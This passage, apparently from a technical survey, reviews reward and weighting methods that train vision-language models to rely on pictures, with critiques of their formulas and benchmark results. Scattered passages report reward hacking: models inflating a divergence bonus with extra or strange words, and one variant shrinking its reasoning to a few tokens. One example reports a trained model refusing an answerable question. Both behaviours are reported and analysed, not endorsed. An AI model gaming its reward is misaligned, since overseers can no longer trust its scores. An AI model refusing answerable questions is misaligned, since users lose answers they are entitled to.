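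Song and colleagues see a related risk in adding the logarithm of *p*/*q* directly to each word's advantage. This logarithm is positive on average, so the model can increase its total by writing more. Their own score, 1 − *q*/*p*, averages to zero over the words a model writes with the original picture, so higher scores for some words are offset by lower scores for others.

As a collapse begins, the reward for correct answers falls, the entropy of both sets of predictions rises, and more of the updates hit the limit that GRPO places on a single step. Wang and colleagues also report a sharp fall in the divergence, which is odd if the model is inflating it. They may be plotting it as a loss, with the sign reversed.

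They tried four remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model at the weight of 0.02:

- A stronger reference penalty prevented the collapse, and the model scored 60.42.
- An entropy term on the predictions with the original picture also prevented it (61.12).
- An entropy term on the predictions with the masked picture only delayed it.
- Entropy terms on both prevented it and gave the best score, 61.66.

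The entropy term on the masked predictions probably helps because it stops the model from raising the divergence just by becoming vague whenever the picture is masked, without reading the original any better. VIGIL, the preference method from the previous section, has no such safeguard, and its predictions in the blind state became much less certain during training. Even with the entropy terms, the model collapsed when the coefficient was 0.01, and no coefficient fixed the runs with γ at 0.04.

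### Paying for dependence on the right region

PAPO's term grows when any part of the picture matters, including the part that misleads. *Evidence-RL* uses its evidence margin *m* instead, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when hiding the evidence region hurts an answer more than hiding control regions does. It then ties this margin to correctness in a single reward:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{ans}} \cdot g(m) + 0.10\, m, \qquad g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.20}\right)$$

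The gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the answer score *R*_ans. The gate is one half when the margin is zero and close to 0 or 1 once the margin passes 0.5 in either direction. The last term is a small bonus meant to break ties.

One example in the paper is a picture of a car with an unusual arrangement of wheels, for which two responses answered "4". The first reasoned from what cars normally have, and received a gate of 0.18 and a reward of 0.11. The second located the wheels in the picture, including a spare, and received a gate of 1.00 and a reward of 0.78. A reward based only on correctness would have been the same for both.

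The training set had 15,314 questions about attributes, counts and positions in COCO photographs. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, none longer than 64 tokens. *Evidence-RL* excluded yes/no questions about whether an object was present from this stage, because in 79% of trial groups for these questions, every response earned the same reward. For counting questions, 90% of groups contained responses with the same answer but different rewards.

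Giving different rewards to responses with the same answer does not necessarily make the rewards better. In another of the paper's examples, the question asks how many colours on a fruit's sticker are not blue. Three responses answered "2" and received rewards of 0.92, 0.57 and 0.26. The highest reward went to a response that had just listed three colours, orange, white and black. Its answer may well have depended on the sticker more than the others did, but it contradicts the response's own list.

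### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

One consequence of the formula conflicts with the stated aim. The table gives the reward for a right answer (*R*_ans = 1) and a wrong answer (*R*_ans = 0) at three margins.

| | Margin +0.7 | Margin 0 | Margin −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.07 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

At a margin of −0.7 the gate is 0.001, which removes almost all the credit for being right. The right answer gets almost the same reward as a wrong one with the same margin, and 0.14 less than a wrong answer with a margin of +0.7. If those were the only two kinds of response in a group, training would make the wrong one more likely. The paper states that correctness remains the dominant influence, but this is true only while the right answer's margin is above about −0.2. Below that, a wrong answer with a high enough margin can get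 a higher reward.

The reward in the appendix is more complicated but has the same problem. There *R*_ans is a weighted sum of two scores computed from log-probabilities, rather than 0 or 1. The wheel example implies a value of about 0.69 for both right answers, so right answers at the three margins would earn roughly 0.76, 0.35 and −0.07. The last figure hardly changes because the gate is near zero at that margin. The code also clips rewards to between −1.25 and 1.00 and subtracts 0.75 for a badly formatted response. The low minimum suggests that *R*_ans can be negative for a wrong answer. With a value of −1, a wrong answer at a margin of +0.7 would earn −0.93, so it would no longer earn more than a right one. But at a margin of −0.7, right and wrong answers would still earn the same reward.

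How much this matters depends on how often right answers have strongly negative margins. A margin of −0.7 means the drop for the evidence region lies 0.87 standard deviations below the mean of the three controls, which can easily happen by chance with so few controls. In the test on counting questions, the evidence region mattered less than the controls in more than a third of cases. In some of those cases the COCO box will have marked the wrong object, so the reward penalises a model for relying on the right one. Giving right answers a minimum gate of, say, 0.5 would preserve the preference for grounded answers and stop the ranking from inverting.

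### What Evidence-RL's model can do

The next table gives accuracy on nine benchmarks for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three models trained from it. SophiaVL-R1's reward includes a reward model's judgement of the written reasoning but no term for dependence on the picture. FREAK contains questions about pictures that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PAPO | SophiaVL-R1 | Evidence-RL |
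|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 81.82 | 90.90 | 82.83 | 88.89 |
| SpatialEval | 59.21 | 64.80 | 61.38 | 63.34 |
| HallusionBench | 68.64 | 69.50 | 66.87 | 70.08 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44 | 47.92 | 47.09 | 54.02 |
| FREAK | 12.18 | 12.80 | 24.18 | 26.40 |
| MathVista | 63.10 | 69.40 | 66.30 | 69.40 |
| MMBench | 84.73 | 82.80 | 87.41 | 87.53 |
| MMMU | 50.63 | 50.50 | 52.18 | 57.47 |
| ScienceQA | 83.98 | 85.60 | 87.64 | 87.08 |
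| **Average** | 61.19 | 63.80 | 63.99 | 67.13 |

Evidence-RL's model has the highest average and improves on the untrained model on every benchmark. PAPO's model beats it on counting and spatial questions, two of the three kinds that Evidence-RL trained on. The counting lead is tiny, as the scores are consistent with a 99-question test on which the two models differ by two answers. FREAK accounts for nearly half of Evidence-RL's average lead over PAPO. It is the benchmark closest to the method's purpose, but SophiaVL-R1 made almost the same gain there without any check on the model's use of the picture. The models in this table were also trained on different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of each reward.

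*Evidence-RL* retrained several methods on Qwen3.5-9B with the same questions and number of steps. One of them, VPPO, weights each response by how much it depends on the picture (Huang et al., *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*). The average scores were 62.46 for the model before this training, 61.22 with a reward for correctness only, 60.68 with VPPO, 41.07 with PAPO and 73.80 with the evidence margin. Three training runs with the evidence margin gave very similar results.

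The 12.58-point gap between training with the margin and training on correctness alone is the best evidence that the margin helps, but it is less clear how. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the correctness-only model scored 36.00, far below the untrained model's 66.21, while the model trained with the margin scored 75.67. Better use of photographs is unlikely to explain a difference of about 40 points on such questions. A plausible alternative explanation is that training on very short responses taught the correctness-only model to stop reasoning before it answers. The model trained with the margin wrote about 50 to 80 tokens of reasoning on held-out questions, but the paper doesn't report this figure for the correctness-only model.

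The gain over the untrained model is probably overstated too. The untrained model's score on VLMsAreBlind, a test of basic shape perception, is given as 46.44, which looks like a copying error. The figure is identical to that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, and all four retrained versions scored between 69.96 and 73.10, including the PAPO version that had broken down. If the true score is near 73, the average gain falls from 11.3 points to about 8.4. The average gains on the other three models were 4.59 points (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), 5.94 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 1.33 (Qwen3-VL-8B).

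PAPO's collapse in this comparison fits what Wang and colleagues found with larger models. The retrained model repeated segments of text in 25% of responses and hit the 24,000-token limit in 58%. But the paper's list of settings does not give the weight on PAPO's term or mention the entropy terms, and the right settings for both depend on the model. The result shows that PAPO is fragile, but it is little evidence of how a tuned version would compare.

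Models can also game the evidence margin. In one variant, *Evidence-RL* averaged the margin over the whole reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. The model learned to raise the average by dropping words that did not depend on the picture, whereas PAPO's models had inflated their score by adding strange words. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens, against 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds" before its answer. The training reward was much higher than in the standard version, but the average benchmark gain was slightly lower (10.60 against 11.34). Scoring only the final answer prevents this shortening because the answer is already one word.

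Rewarding dependence on pictures can also discourage a model from using what it knows. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank placeholder image. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The untrained model chose 20 tons. The trained model said it could not tell from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour. Declining to answer would be right for a question about the truck in a particular photograph, but this question needs no photograph, and a useful assistant should answer it.

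### Hiding what the model attends to

*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps PAPO's objective but produces the altered state by intervening in the language model's attention instead of changing the pixels. Wherever a text position's attention weight on a visual token is more than two standard deviations above the mean, the method replaces the content that position would collect from the token with the average of all the visual tokens. The model still attends to the same places but receives only a generic mixture from them. The objective rewards the model for predictions that differ from those it makes in this altered state.

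With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on ViRL39K and tested on ten benchmarks, the averages were:

| | Baseline | PAPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.88 | 54.59 | 55.30 |
| DAPO | 55.60 | 57.24 | 58.49 |

The differences are small but go in the same direction in both rows, and PAPO's gain over GRPO is smaller here than in its own paper. The error bars do not cover the variation between training runs. On the 7-billion-parameter model, CFPO averaged 63.43 and PAPO 62.30. CFPO's lead on Qwen3-VL-2B is much larger (55.92 against 49.30) but hard to interpret, because Yu and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the PAPO paper, and a difference in test settings could explain part of the lead.

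The choice of what replaces the visual tokens matters about as much as the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with the average of the text tokens, the score was 53.87, no better than plain GRPO. Replacing them with noise gave 55.01. A training step took 54% longer than with GRPO, partly because the intervention prevents the use of fast attention code.

CFPO assumes that the model attends most to the evidence. If the model attends to the wrong object, the method hides that object and rewards the model for depending on it. Yu and colleagues say their method corrects misplaced attention, among other faults, but nothing in the objective identifies the right place to attend, so any correction has to come from the ordinary reward for right answers. Their examples also support the method less clearly than the accuracy figures do. In one, the question is how many pieces of pizza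 would remain if half were eaten, and the right answer is 2. The CFPO model answers correctly, but its reasoning is that all the slices have been taken out and that one piece therefore remains in each half.

Yu and colleagues also copy PAPO's entropy formula but explain it differently. Wang and colleagues say the term keeps entropy low, while Yu and colleagues say it preserves exploration, which requires entropy to stay high. Yu and colleagues therefore read a rise in the plotted "entropy loss" as a sign that the model has become too certain, and their explanation matches the printed formula. Both groups report that the term prevents collapse, so at least one of them has probably misdescribed what it does.

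### A bonus limited by rank

Zhu and colleagues sketch a more cautious reward in the paper that introduces the *VisualFLIP* test. Their method, grounded masking reinforcement learning, mixes noise into the pixels inside a box around the evidence. For each of eight responses to a prompt, it sums over all the words the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original picture and with the altered one. It then ranks the eight sums and converts each rank into a bonus between −0.10 and +0.10, which it adds to the ordinary reward.

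If that reward is 1 or 0, a right answer always earns at least 0.90 and a wrong one at most 0.10, so the inversion in Evidence-RL's formula cannot happen. Because responses are ranked, one with a very large divergence also gains no more than one just ahead of the rest.

The ranked bonus still has two loopholes. First, longer responses tend to rank higher because the ranking uses a sum over words, although Zhu and colleagues say that ranking reduces the influence of length. Second, the bonus is small only until GRPO normalises it. When all eight responses are wrong, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches them to advantages between −1.53 and +1.53. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, and no bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1. The model therefore gets its strongest push towards picture-dependent text when every answer is wrong. The tie-breaking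 part of Evidence-RL's reward has the same property.

Reweighting avoids this. VPPO and *ASTERISM* (2026), which deals with prompts containing several pictures, use the measured dependence to scale the advantages that GRPO has already computed, so an advantage of zero stays zero. But this also means the model learns nothing from a group where every response earns the same reward.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 questions, once with ordinary GRPO and once with the bonus. On *VisualFLIP*, pair accuracy was 8.5% for the untrained model, 12.2% with ordinary GRPO and 13.7% with the bonus. The collapse rates were 48.8%, 44.1% and 42.6%, so ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement on both measures. These figures are averages over the four categories of edit, whereas the untrained model's results given earlier are averages over all pairs.

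The bonus helped most on edits that changed a single visible value, which a box can cover, lowering the collapse rate from 50.4% to 45.3%. A box around one object does not contain a rule that connects several objects, such as the angle of a mirror, and on edits that changed such rules, pair accuracy fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.4%. These results come from one training run on one model, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a model trained for much longer could still learn to raise its rank with irrelevant words.

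## Concentrating training on the words and examples that need the picture

GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage. In the response "The angle at B is 40°, so the other two add up to 140°", only "B" and "40" have to come from the diagram, since "140" follows by arithmetic and the rest is grammar. Training still pushes the probabilities of all the words up or down together, and a bonus such as PAPO's also rewards the model for making "so" depend on the picture.

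Few words need the picture. Feng had a sample of responses to reasoning questions marked by hand, and about 12% of the tokens were visually grounded. Ye and colleagues measured the KL divergence for every token that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote about geometry problems. Most values were close to zero, and a few were very large.

Ye and colleagues also argue that words that don't depend on the picture harm training by making the update noisier. Each word adds its own gradient, multiplied by the shared advantage, to the update. If these gradients are unrelated to each other, their squared sizes add up, so shrinking the gradients of words that don't depend on the picture to a tenth cuts the noise they add to a hundredth. The argument assumes that the model has nothing to learn from these words, which is doubtful because a chain of reasoning can go wrong at a word like "so".

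### Choosing the material before training

Lee and Hwang use visual information gain to filter the data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model that has learned to caption pictures learns to answer questions about them. The method has three steps:

1. The captioning model scores the reference answer of every example, with a heavily blurred picture as the altered image.
2. The 70% of examples with the highest average gain stay in the training set. The lowest gain among them becomes the threshold.
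3. Within those examples, only tokens whose own gain reaches the threshold count towards the loss. The model still receives the other tokens as input.

Examples without a picture stay as they are. Scoring took about six hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and tuning took seven hours on eight larger ones.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained this way on 38 million answer tokens instead of 59 million, and it improved on all the benchmarks. The share of its answers with invented content on MMHal-Bench fell from 71.3% to 62.8%, and its MMBench score rose from 65.5 to 66.3. The 13-billion-parameter version was trained on only 12 million tokens and also improved on all of them.

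The filter is less selective on the smaller model than its description suggests. The threshold there was −0.021, so "the", with a gain of 0.03, and "of", with 0.01, both passed. The filter mainly removed words that the real picture had made less likely. On the 13-billion-parameter model the threshold was 0.046, high enough to exclude most words like "the" and "of".

It is also unclear which step produces the improvement. Lee and Hwang write that choosing examples alone beats training on all the data, but their table shows the MMBench score falling from 65.46 to 57.56. Training on a random 70% of the examples gave 55.97, and adding the token filter to the chosen examples raised the score to 66.33. A nine-point loss from dropping a random 30% of the data is surprisingly large, and so is the recovery, so something besides the selection may have differed between these runs. The rate of invented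 content after choosing examples alone also differs between two versions of the same comparison, at 68.1% in one and 63.5% in the other.

A test with misleading text gives better evidence. Lee and Hwang added a false description to questions about photographs. With the false text, the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 32.1% correctly and the selectively trained version answered 42.3%. Visual contrastive decoding reached only 33.5%. Without the false text, the ordinary and selectively trained models were about equally accurate (77.9% and 78.2%).

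### Letting a larger model set the weights

Feng's VC-OPD takes its scores from a second, larger model. It builds on on-policy distillation, in which a small model (the student) writes a response and a larger one (the teacher) assigns a probability to each word of it. Training raises the words that the teacher finds more likely than the student does and lowers the others. VC-OPD keeps that direction and changes only the size of each push. The teacher scores the same response again with 60% of the picture's patches removed, and the teacher's gain Δ for each token becomes a weight:

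$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_t - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here τ is a threshold and *T* controls how sharply the weight rises around it. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response. Suppose τ is 1 and *T* is 0.5, and the teacher gives "40" a probability of 0.9 with the full picture and 0.1 with the damaged one. The gain for "40" is 2.2 and its weight is 0.92. If the response's nine other words have no gain, each gets a weight of 0.12. After rescaling, "40" counts 4.6 times as much as in ordinary distillation, and each other word counts 0.6 times as much.

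The table gives average accuracy over seven reasoning benchmarks for models from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

| Student | Teacher | Untrained student | Ordinary distillation | VC-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7B | 40.81 | 46.64 | 48.87 |
| 3B | 32B | 40.81 | 50.99 | 53.87 |
| 7B | 32B | 50.59 | 54.76 | 57.41 |

Students from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families gained 2.0 to 2.6 points over ordinary distillation, but not all of this gain comes from the weights. In the first row, the weights added 1.50 points to the fairer baseline of 47.37, which includes the preliminary copying phase. In the second row, more than half of the gain comes from one benchmark, Geometry3K, where the student's accuracy rose from 45.09 to 57.58, above the 55.40 of the larger student with the same teacher. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 1.27 points.

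Related methods divide the loss differently. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits the tokens into two groups by how much the teacher depends on the picture, averages the loss within each group, and adds the two averages. If the high-dependence group holds ten tokens out of a hundred, each of them counts nine times as much as a token in the other group. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) splits the whole loss into a language part and a visual part, without selecting tokens. It reports that the gradients of the two parts are nearly at right angles, so reducing one does little for the other. But two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this alone doesn't show that the parts correspond to separate skills.

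### Weighting reinforcement learning word by word

Perception-grounded policy optimization (PGPO), the method of Ye and colleagues, applies the same idea without a teacher. The model in training runs a second time with its attention to the picture blocked, which gives a KL estimate for each token. PGPO takes the logarithm of one plus that estimate, so that a few huge values don't swamp the rest, and stretches the results so that the lowest in each response is 0 and the highest is 1. Call this score *d*. The weight is

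$$\omega(d) = \begin{cases} d/0.4 & \text{if } d < 0.4 \\ 1 + 2\,\dfrac{d-0.4}{0.6} & \text{if } d \ge 0.4 \end{cases}$$

The method rescales the weights to average 1 and multiplies the response's advantage by each word's weight. For example, if a ten-word response has a divergence of 5 for "40", 1 for two other words, and 0 for the remaining seven, the final weights are 6.1 for "40", 2.0 for each of the two, and 0 for the seven.

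This design has two weaknesses. First, the scale is relative, so the most picture-dependent word in a response always gets the top score, even if no word depends much on the picture. Second, the weight doesn't depend on whether the word was right. If the model reads "40" correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake, the response's advantage is negative and training lowers the probability of "40" the most. VC-OPD is less prone to the second problem because the teacher judges each word separately and would probably approve of a correct "40".

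Ye and colleagues trained on ViRL39K with DAPO as the base method. Their main result, an 18.7% gain, is the difference in percentage points from the untrained model, and DAPO alone accounts for about 16.6 of those points. The averages below cover seven benchmarks and a subset of one of them.

| Model | Untrained | DAPO | PAPO | VPPO | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.30 | 43.84 | 45.19 | 45.31 | 46.00 |
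| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.97 | 52.69 | 53.58 | 54.08 | 54.70 |

The weights therefore add about 2 points to DAPO and increase training time by 10.6% on the smaller model. The lead over VPPO, the Huang et al. method that updates only on the most picture-dependent tokens, is 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is close to the variation between training runs found in other studies. The result also depends on the settings. Ye and colleagues tried six combinations of threshold and boost on the smaller model, and two scored below plain DAPO on MathVerse. They chose the best combination using benchmarks that are also included in the table's results.

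Reducing the weight of non-visual words helped more than increasing the weight of visual ones. On MathVerse, DAPO scored 58.76, boosting alone 59.04, suppression alone 60.34, and the two together 62.06. This fits the argument about noise, but suppression can go too far. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on only the most picture-sensitive 20 to 80% of tokens. In 34 of 35 combinations of token share and benchmark, the model did worse than with GRPO on all tokens. With only the top 20% of tokens, accuracy on MathVerse was 38.6, compared with 50.8 for all tokens.

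Training only on the tokens where the model was least certain of the next word also fell short, by smaller margins. These are often points where an argument could go several ways. Lu and colleagues got better results than ordinary GRPO by weighting both kinds of token together, and *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) combines the same two signals. Feng found a similar but smaller drop, from an average of 48.87 to 48.17, after replacing the gradual weights with a yes-or-no choice.

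The benefit can also disappear. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, retrained VPPO and GRPO on Geometry3K under identical settings. With the 3-billion-parameter model, VPPO averaged 35.38 and GRPO 35.20; with the larger model, they averaged 42.01 and 41.98. But training was only one pass over roughly 2,100 problems in batches of 128, or about sixteen updates, perhaps too few for a difference to appear.

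### Rewarding attention where the picture matters

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses the picture-dependent words to decide where to check the model's attention. Its training set has 19,200 examples, in which Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial Google model, drew boxes around the evidence for the known answer.

In the first stage, the prompt ends with an instruction to gather the relevant visual cues into a special "focus" token. An additional loss trains that token to place 80% of its attention to the picture inside the boxes. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The method masks the boxes, runs the response again, and marks the tokens whose KL divergence between the two runs is high. It then divides the average attention of these tokens to the picture by that of the other tokens. A response with the right answer and a ratio above 2 gets an extra reward of 1.

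GRPO normalises the two rewards separately and adds the second advantage to the first, with a weight of 0.3 for the larger model. If four of eight answers are right and two of those four pass the attention test, the combined advantages are +1.52 for the two that pass, +0.83 for the other two right answers and −1.17 for the wrong ones. A wrong answer cannot earn the second reward, so it cannot score higher than a right one, which is possible under Evidence-RL's formula. When all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, which also avoids the loophole in Zhu and colleagues' ranked bonus.

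Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 45.5 on seven benchmarks before training, 47.9 with GRPO, 49.5 with VPPO and 51.3 with the full method. The full method's 3.4-point gain over GRPO consists of 0.7 points from supervised training on the same examples without the focus token, 0.6 from the focus token and 2.1 from the attention reward. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points over GRPO.

The reward counts attention to any part of the picture. The boxes determine only which words the method checks, so a response can pass even if those words attend to the wrong part of the diagram.

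*Faithful-MR1* attributes the gains to the model making better use of what it has seen. Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts needed for each of 788 geometry and function problems, then judged how many of them each response stated correctly (coverage) and how many of those correctly stated facts its reasoning then relied on (use).

| Model | Coverage | Use | Coverage × use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
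| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| With VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| With Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

The fourth column, calculated from the previous two, is the share of all needed facts that a response both stated and relied on. This share did not rise with either method, while accuracy rose by 15 to 19 points. The trained model wrote shorter responses that stated fewer facts and left fewer of them unused. By this measure, most of the improvement did not come from using more of the picture. It may have come from better reasoning from the same facts or a more reliable answer format.

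### Evidence that the model already ignores

The four methods differ in the altered image, in which model does the scoring, and in what the score controls.

| Method | Altered image | Model that supplies the scores | When it scores | What the score controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hwang | Heavy blur | The model itself, after caption training | Once, before tuning | Which examples and tokens enter the loss |
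| Feng | 60% of patches removed | A larger, fixed teacher | For each new response | Size of each token's update |
| Ye and colleagues | Attention to the picture blocked | The model in training | For each new response | Size of each token's update |
| *Faithful-MR1* | Evidence boxes masked | The model in training | For each new response | Where to check attention for a reward |

These methods all identify important words by how much their predictions change when the picture changes, so a prediction that should change but doesn't gets little weight. Suppose a model answers "yellow" for a purple banana with nearly the same probability whether or not the fruit is visible. Under PGPO, the divergence for "yellow" is close to zero, so the one word that needs correcting receives almost none of the penalty.

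Lee and Hwang's filter scores the reference answer, "purple", but has the same problem. If "purple" is equally unlikely with the real and the blurred picture, its gain is zero. That would narrowly pass the threshold for the 7-billion-parameter model and fail the one for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the loss on the word is very high and the model has a lot to learn from it. The filter also scores each example only once, so a word dropped at the start stays out even if the model later learns to recognise colours.

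Recomputing the scores during training helps only once the model has begun to use the evidence. Ye and colleagues report that average dependence on the picture rose steadily under PGPO. The average could have risen because new words came to depend on the picture or because the same words came to depend on it more strongly, and only the first would ease the problem.

A teacher's scores avoid the student's blind spots but introduce the teacher's own. Feng found that hand-marked tokens made up 52.1% of the top 10% ranked by teacher gain, compared with 31.8% of the top 10% ranked by the gap between teacher and student. The top 10% by teacher gain included 45.4% of all marked tokens, so more than half of the visually grounded tokens fell outside the group that VC-OPD emphasises.

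Some of those misses are probably harmless. Once a response has stated that AB is 10, a later "10" is predictable from the text, so its gain will be low even though the number first came from the diagram. Feng did find that responses depend more on the picture early than late. The gradual weights also still give the missed words some influence. But the count does not distinguish repeated words from evidence that the teacher overlooked.

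The first stage of *Faithful-MR1* doesn't rely on the model's sensitivity, since the boxes specify where the focus token should attend whether or not the model was using those regions. Cho and colleagues go further and test perception directly. During training, their model answers separate questions about each diagram, such as what length is marked on AB, and the results train only the vision encoder. A misread label then counts as an error even if the model would have ignored it in its main answer. In the same short runs in which VPPO barely differed from GRPO, this method scored 2.0 points above GRPO with both model sizes. The method depends on another model to write the questions. It also changes both which part of the network learns and what it learns from, so the gain can't be attributed to the direct test alone. A cleaner experiment would train one model with weights from its own sensitivity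 and another with weights from human marks, keeping everything else the same.

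## Whether the training gains come from looking

Most of the training gains described so far are higher scores on tests with pictures. A model can score higher by looking more closely at the pictures, but also by reasoning better, formatting its answers correctly or guessing better from the wording. Testing the trained model on image pairs does not fully show which of these caused the gain. Suppose training has only improved a model's algebra. It will solve more geometry problems but still fail without the diagram, because it needs the lengths marked there. Its gain depends on the picture at test time, although training did not improve how it reads diagrams.

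To find out what the training pictures contributed, researchers can pair the training runs as well. They train one copy of a model with real pictures and another with blank ones, keep the questions, the reward and the number of steps the same, and test both copies on real pictures. The run with blank pictures is blind training. If *A*₀ is the accuracy before training, the share of the gain that blind training reproduces is

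$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{blind}} - A_0}{A_{\text{real}} - A_0}$$

The closer the share ρ is to 1, the less the model needed the training pictures for its gain. The part of the gain that came from learning to look is at most the remainder, 1 − ρ, and probably less, because real pictures also let a model solve more of the training problems. Reinforcement learning then has more right answers to reinforce, including those that are right because of better algebra.

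### Pointing a model at the wrong regions

An older control keeps the pictures but changes which regions the model is trained to rely on. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) applied it to HINT and SCR, which train a VQA system to rely on regions that people consider relevant. Both methods use a gradient to measure how strongly each region influences an answer. HINT penalises the system if its ranking of the regions differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one does.

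Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with irrelevant regions, which they chose by subtracting each human importance score from 1, and with random scores. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

| Regions that training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline system) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
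| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made no measurable difference. On about 90% of test questions, the versions trained on relevant regions and the others were either both right or both wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. All versions lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Forgetting the common answers helps on VQA-CP v2, where they change between training and test. On VQA v2, where they stay the same, accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

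To test this explanation, they trained without the regions. On a fixed 1% of the training questions, they added a loss that pushed the score of every answer towards zero, with the picture intact. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose to 48.9%. In their early counterfactual methods, Chen and colleagues and Teney and colleagues also trained systems towards zero scores, but on pictures with the evidence removed, so some of their gain on VQA-CP may have come from the zero targets rather than from the missing evidence.

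Training on relevant regions had some effect on which regions influenced the systems' answers. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers for which the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones. This share was lower than after training on the wrong regions, but it was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

### Reinforcement learning on blank pictures

Six years later, blind training gave a similar result for vision-language models. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on three datasets: Geometry3K, the mathematics collection MMR1-V0, and CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with real pictures. The last column is calculated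 from the others.

| Training data | Model size | Untrained | Real pictures | Blank pictures | Share of gain from blind training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 3B | 39.72 | 44.74 | 42.25 | 50% |
| Geometry3K | 7B | 50.89 | 53.52 | 53.15 | 86% |
| MMR1-V0 | 3B | 39.72 | 48.23 | 46.78 | 83% |
| MMR1-V0 | 7B | 50.89 | 55.31 | 54.79 | 88% |
| CLEVR | 3B | 39.72 | 43.24 | 42.24 | 72% |
| CLEVR | 7B | 50.89 | 51.93 | 52.37 | 142% |

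The shares for the larger model are imprecise because its gains are small. On CLEVR, a change of half a point in one run would move the share by almost 50 percentage points. But blind training recovered at least half of the gain in all six comparisons.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also trained on Geometry3K with random pictures instead of the right ones. The larger model scored 54.23, higher than when it trained with the right pictures. Trained with the right pictures but no question text, it scored 53.51. Many of the diagrams have their measurements printed on them, so the model still had problems to solve without the text. The similar scores suggest that GRPO mainly strengthened reasoning that the model could practise on almost any part of the input.

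A model can learn something in a blind run because it sometimes answers correctly without the picture. The larger model answered 9.7% of Geometry3K questions correctly with a blank image. GRPO makes these correct responses more likely, and some of them contain sound reasoning as well as a lucky guess.

Keeping only training questions that need the picture does not remove the effect. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to select such questions in physics and mathematics, then trained two models with the real pictures or with black ones. Even if no single problem is solvable without its picture, thousands of them share formulas, answer ranges and phrasing, which a model can learn from the text.

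Their test has 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first version is all text. The next two move the structure of the system (a circuit's layout, for example) and then its labelled quantities into a diagram, and the last puts the whole problem into one image. A model that had learned to read diagrams should improve most on the later versions. Qwen3-VL-4B improved on all of them, and slightly more after blind training:

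| Training | All text | All in one image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Real pictures | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Black pictures | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The gap widened after training partly because accuracy rose. The all-image score fell only from 65% of the all-text score to 59% after training with real pictures, and to 62% after training with black ones. But training with real pictures did not narrow the gap in either absolute or relative terms.

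Xiang and colleagues traced the blind gain to the question text by deleting increasing amounts of it. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, the best gain during blind training was about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and nearly zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a test of school mathematics, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. Deleting only one kind of text, such as the formulas or the numbers, usually left some gain, so the useful cues were spread through the text.

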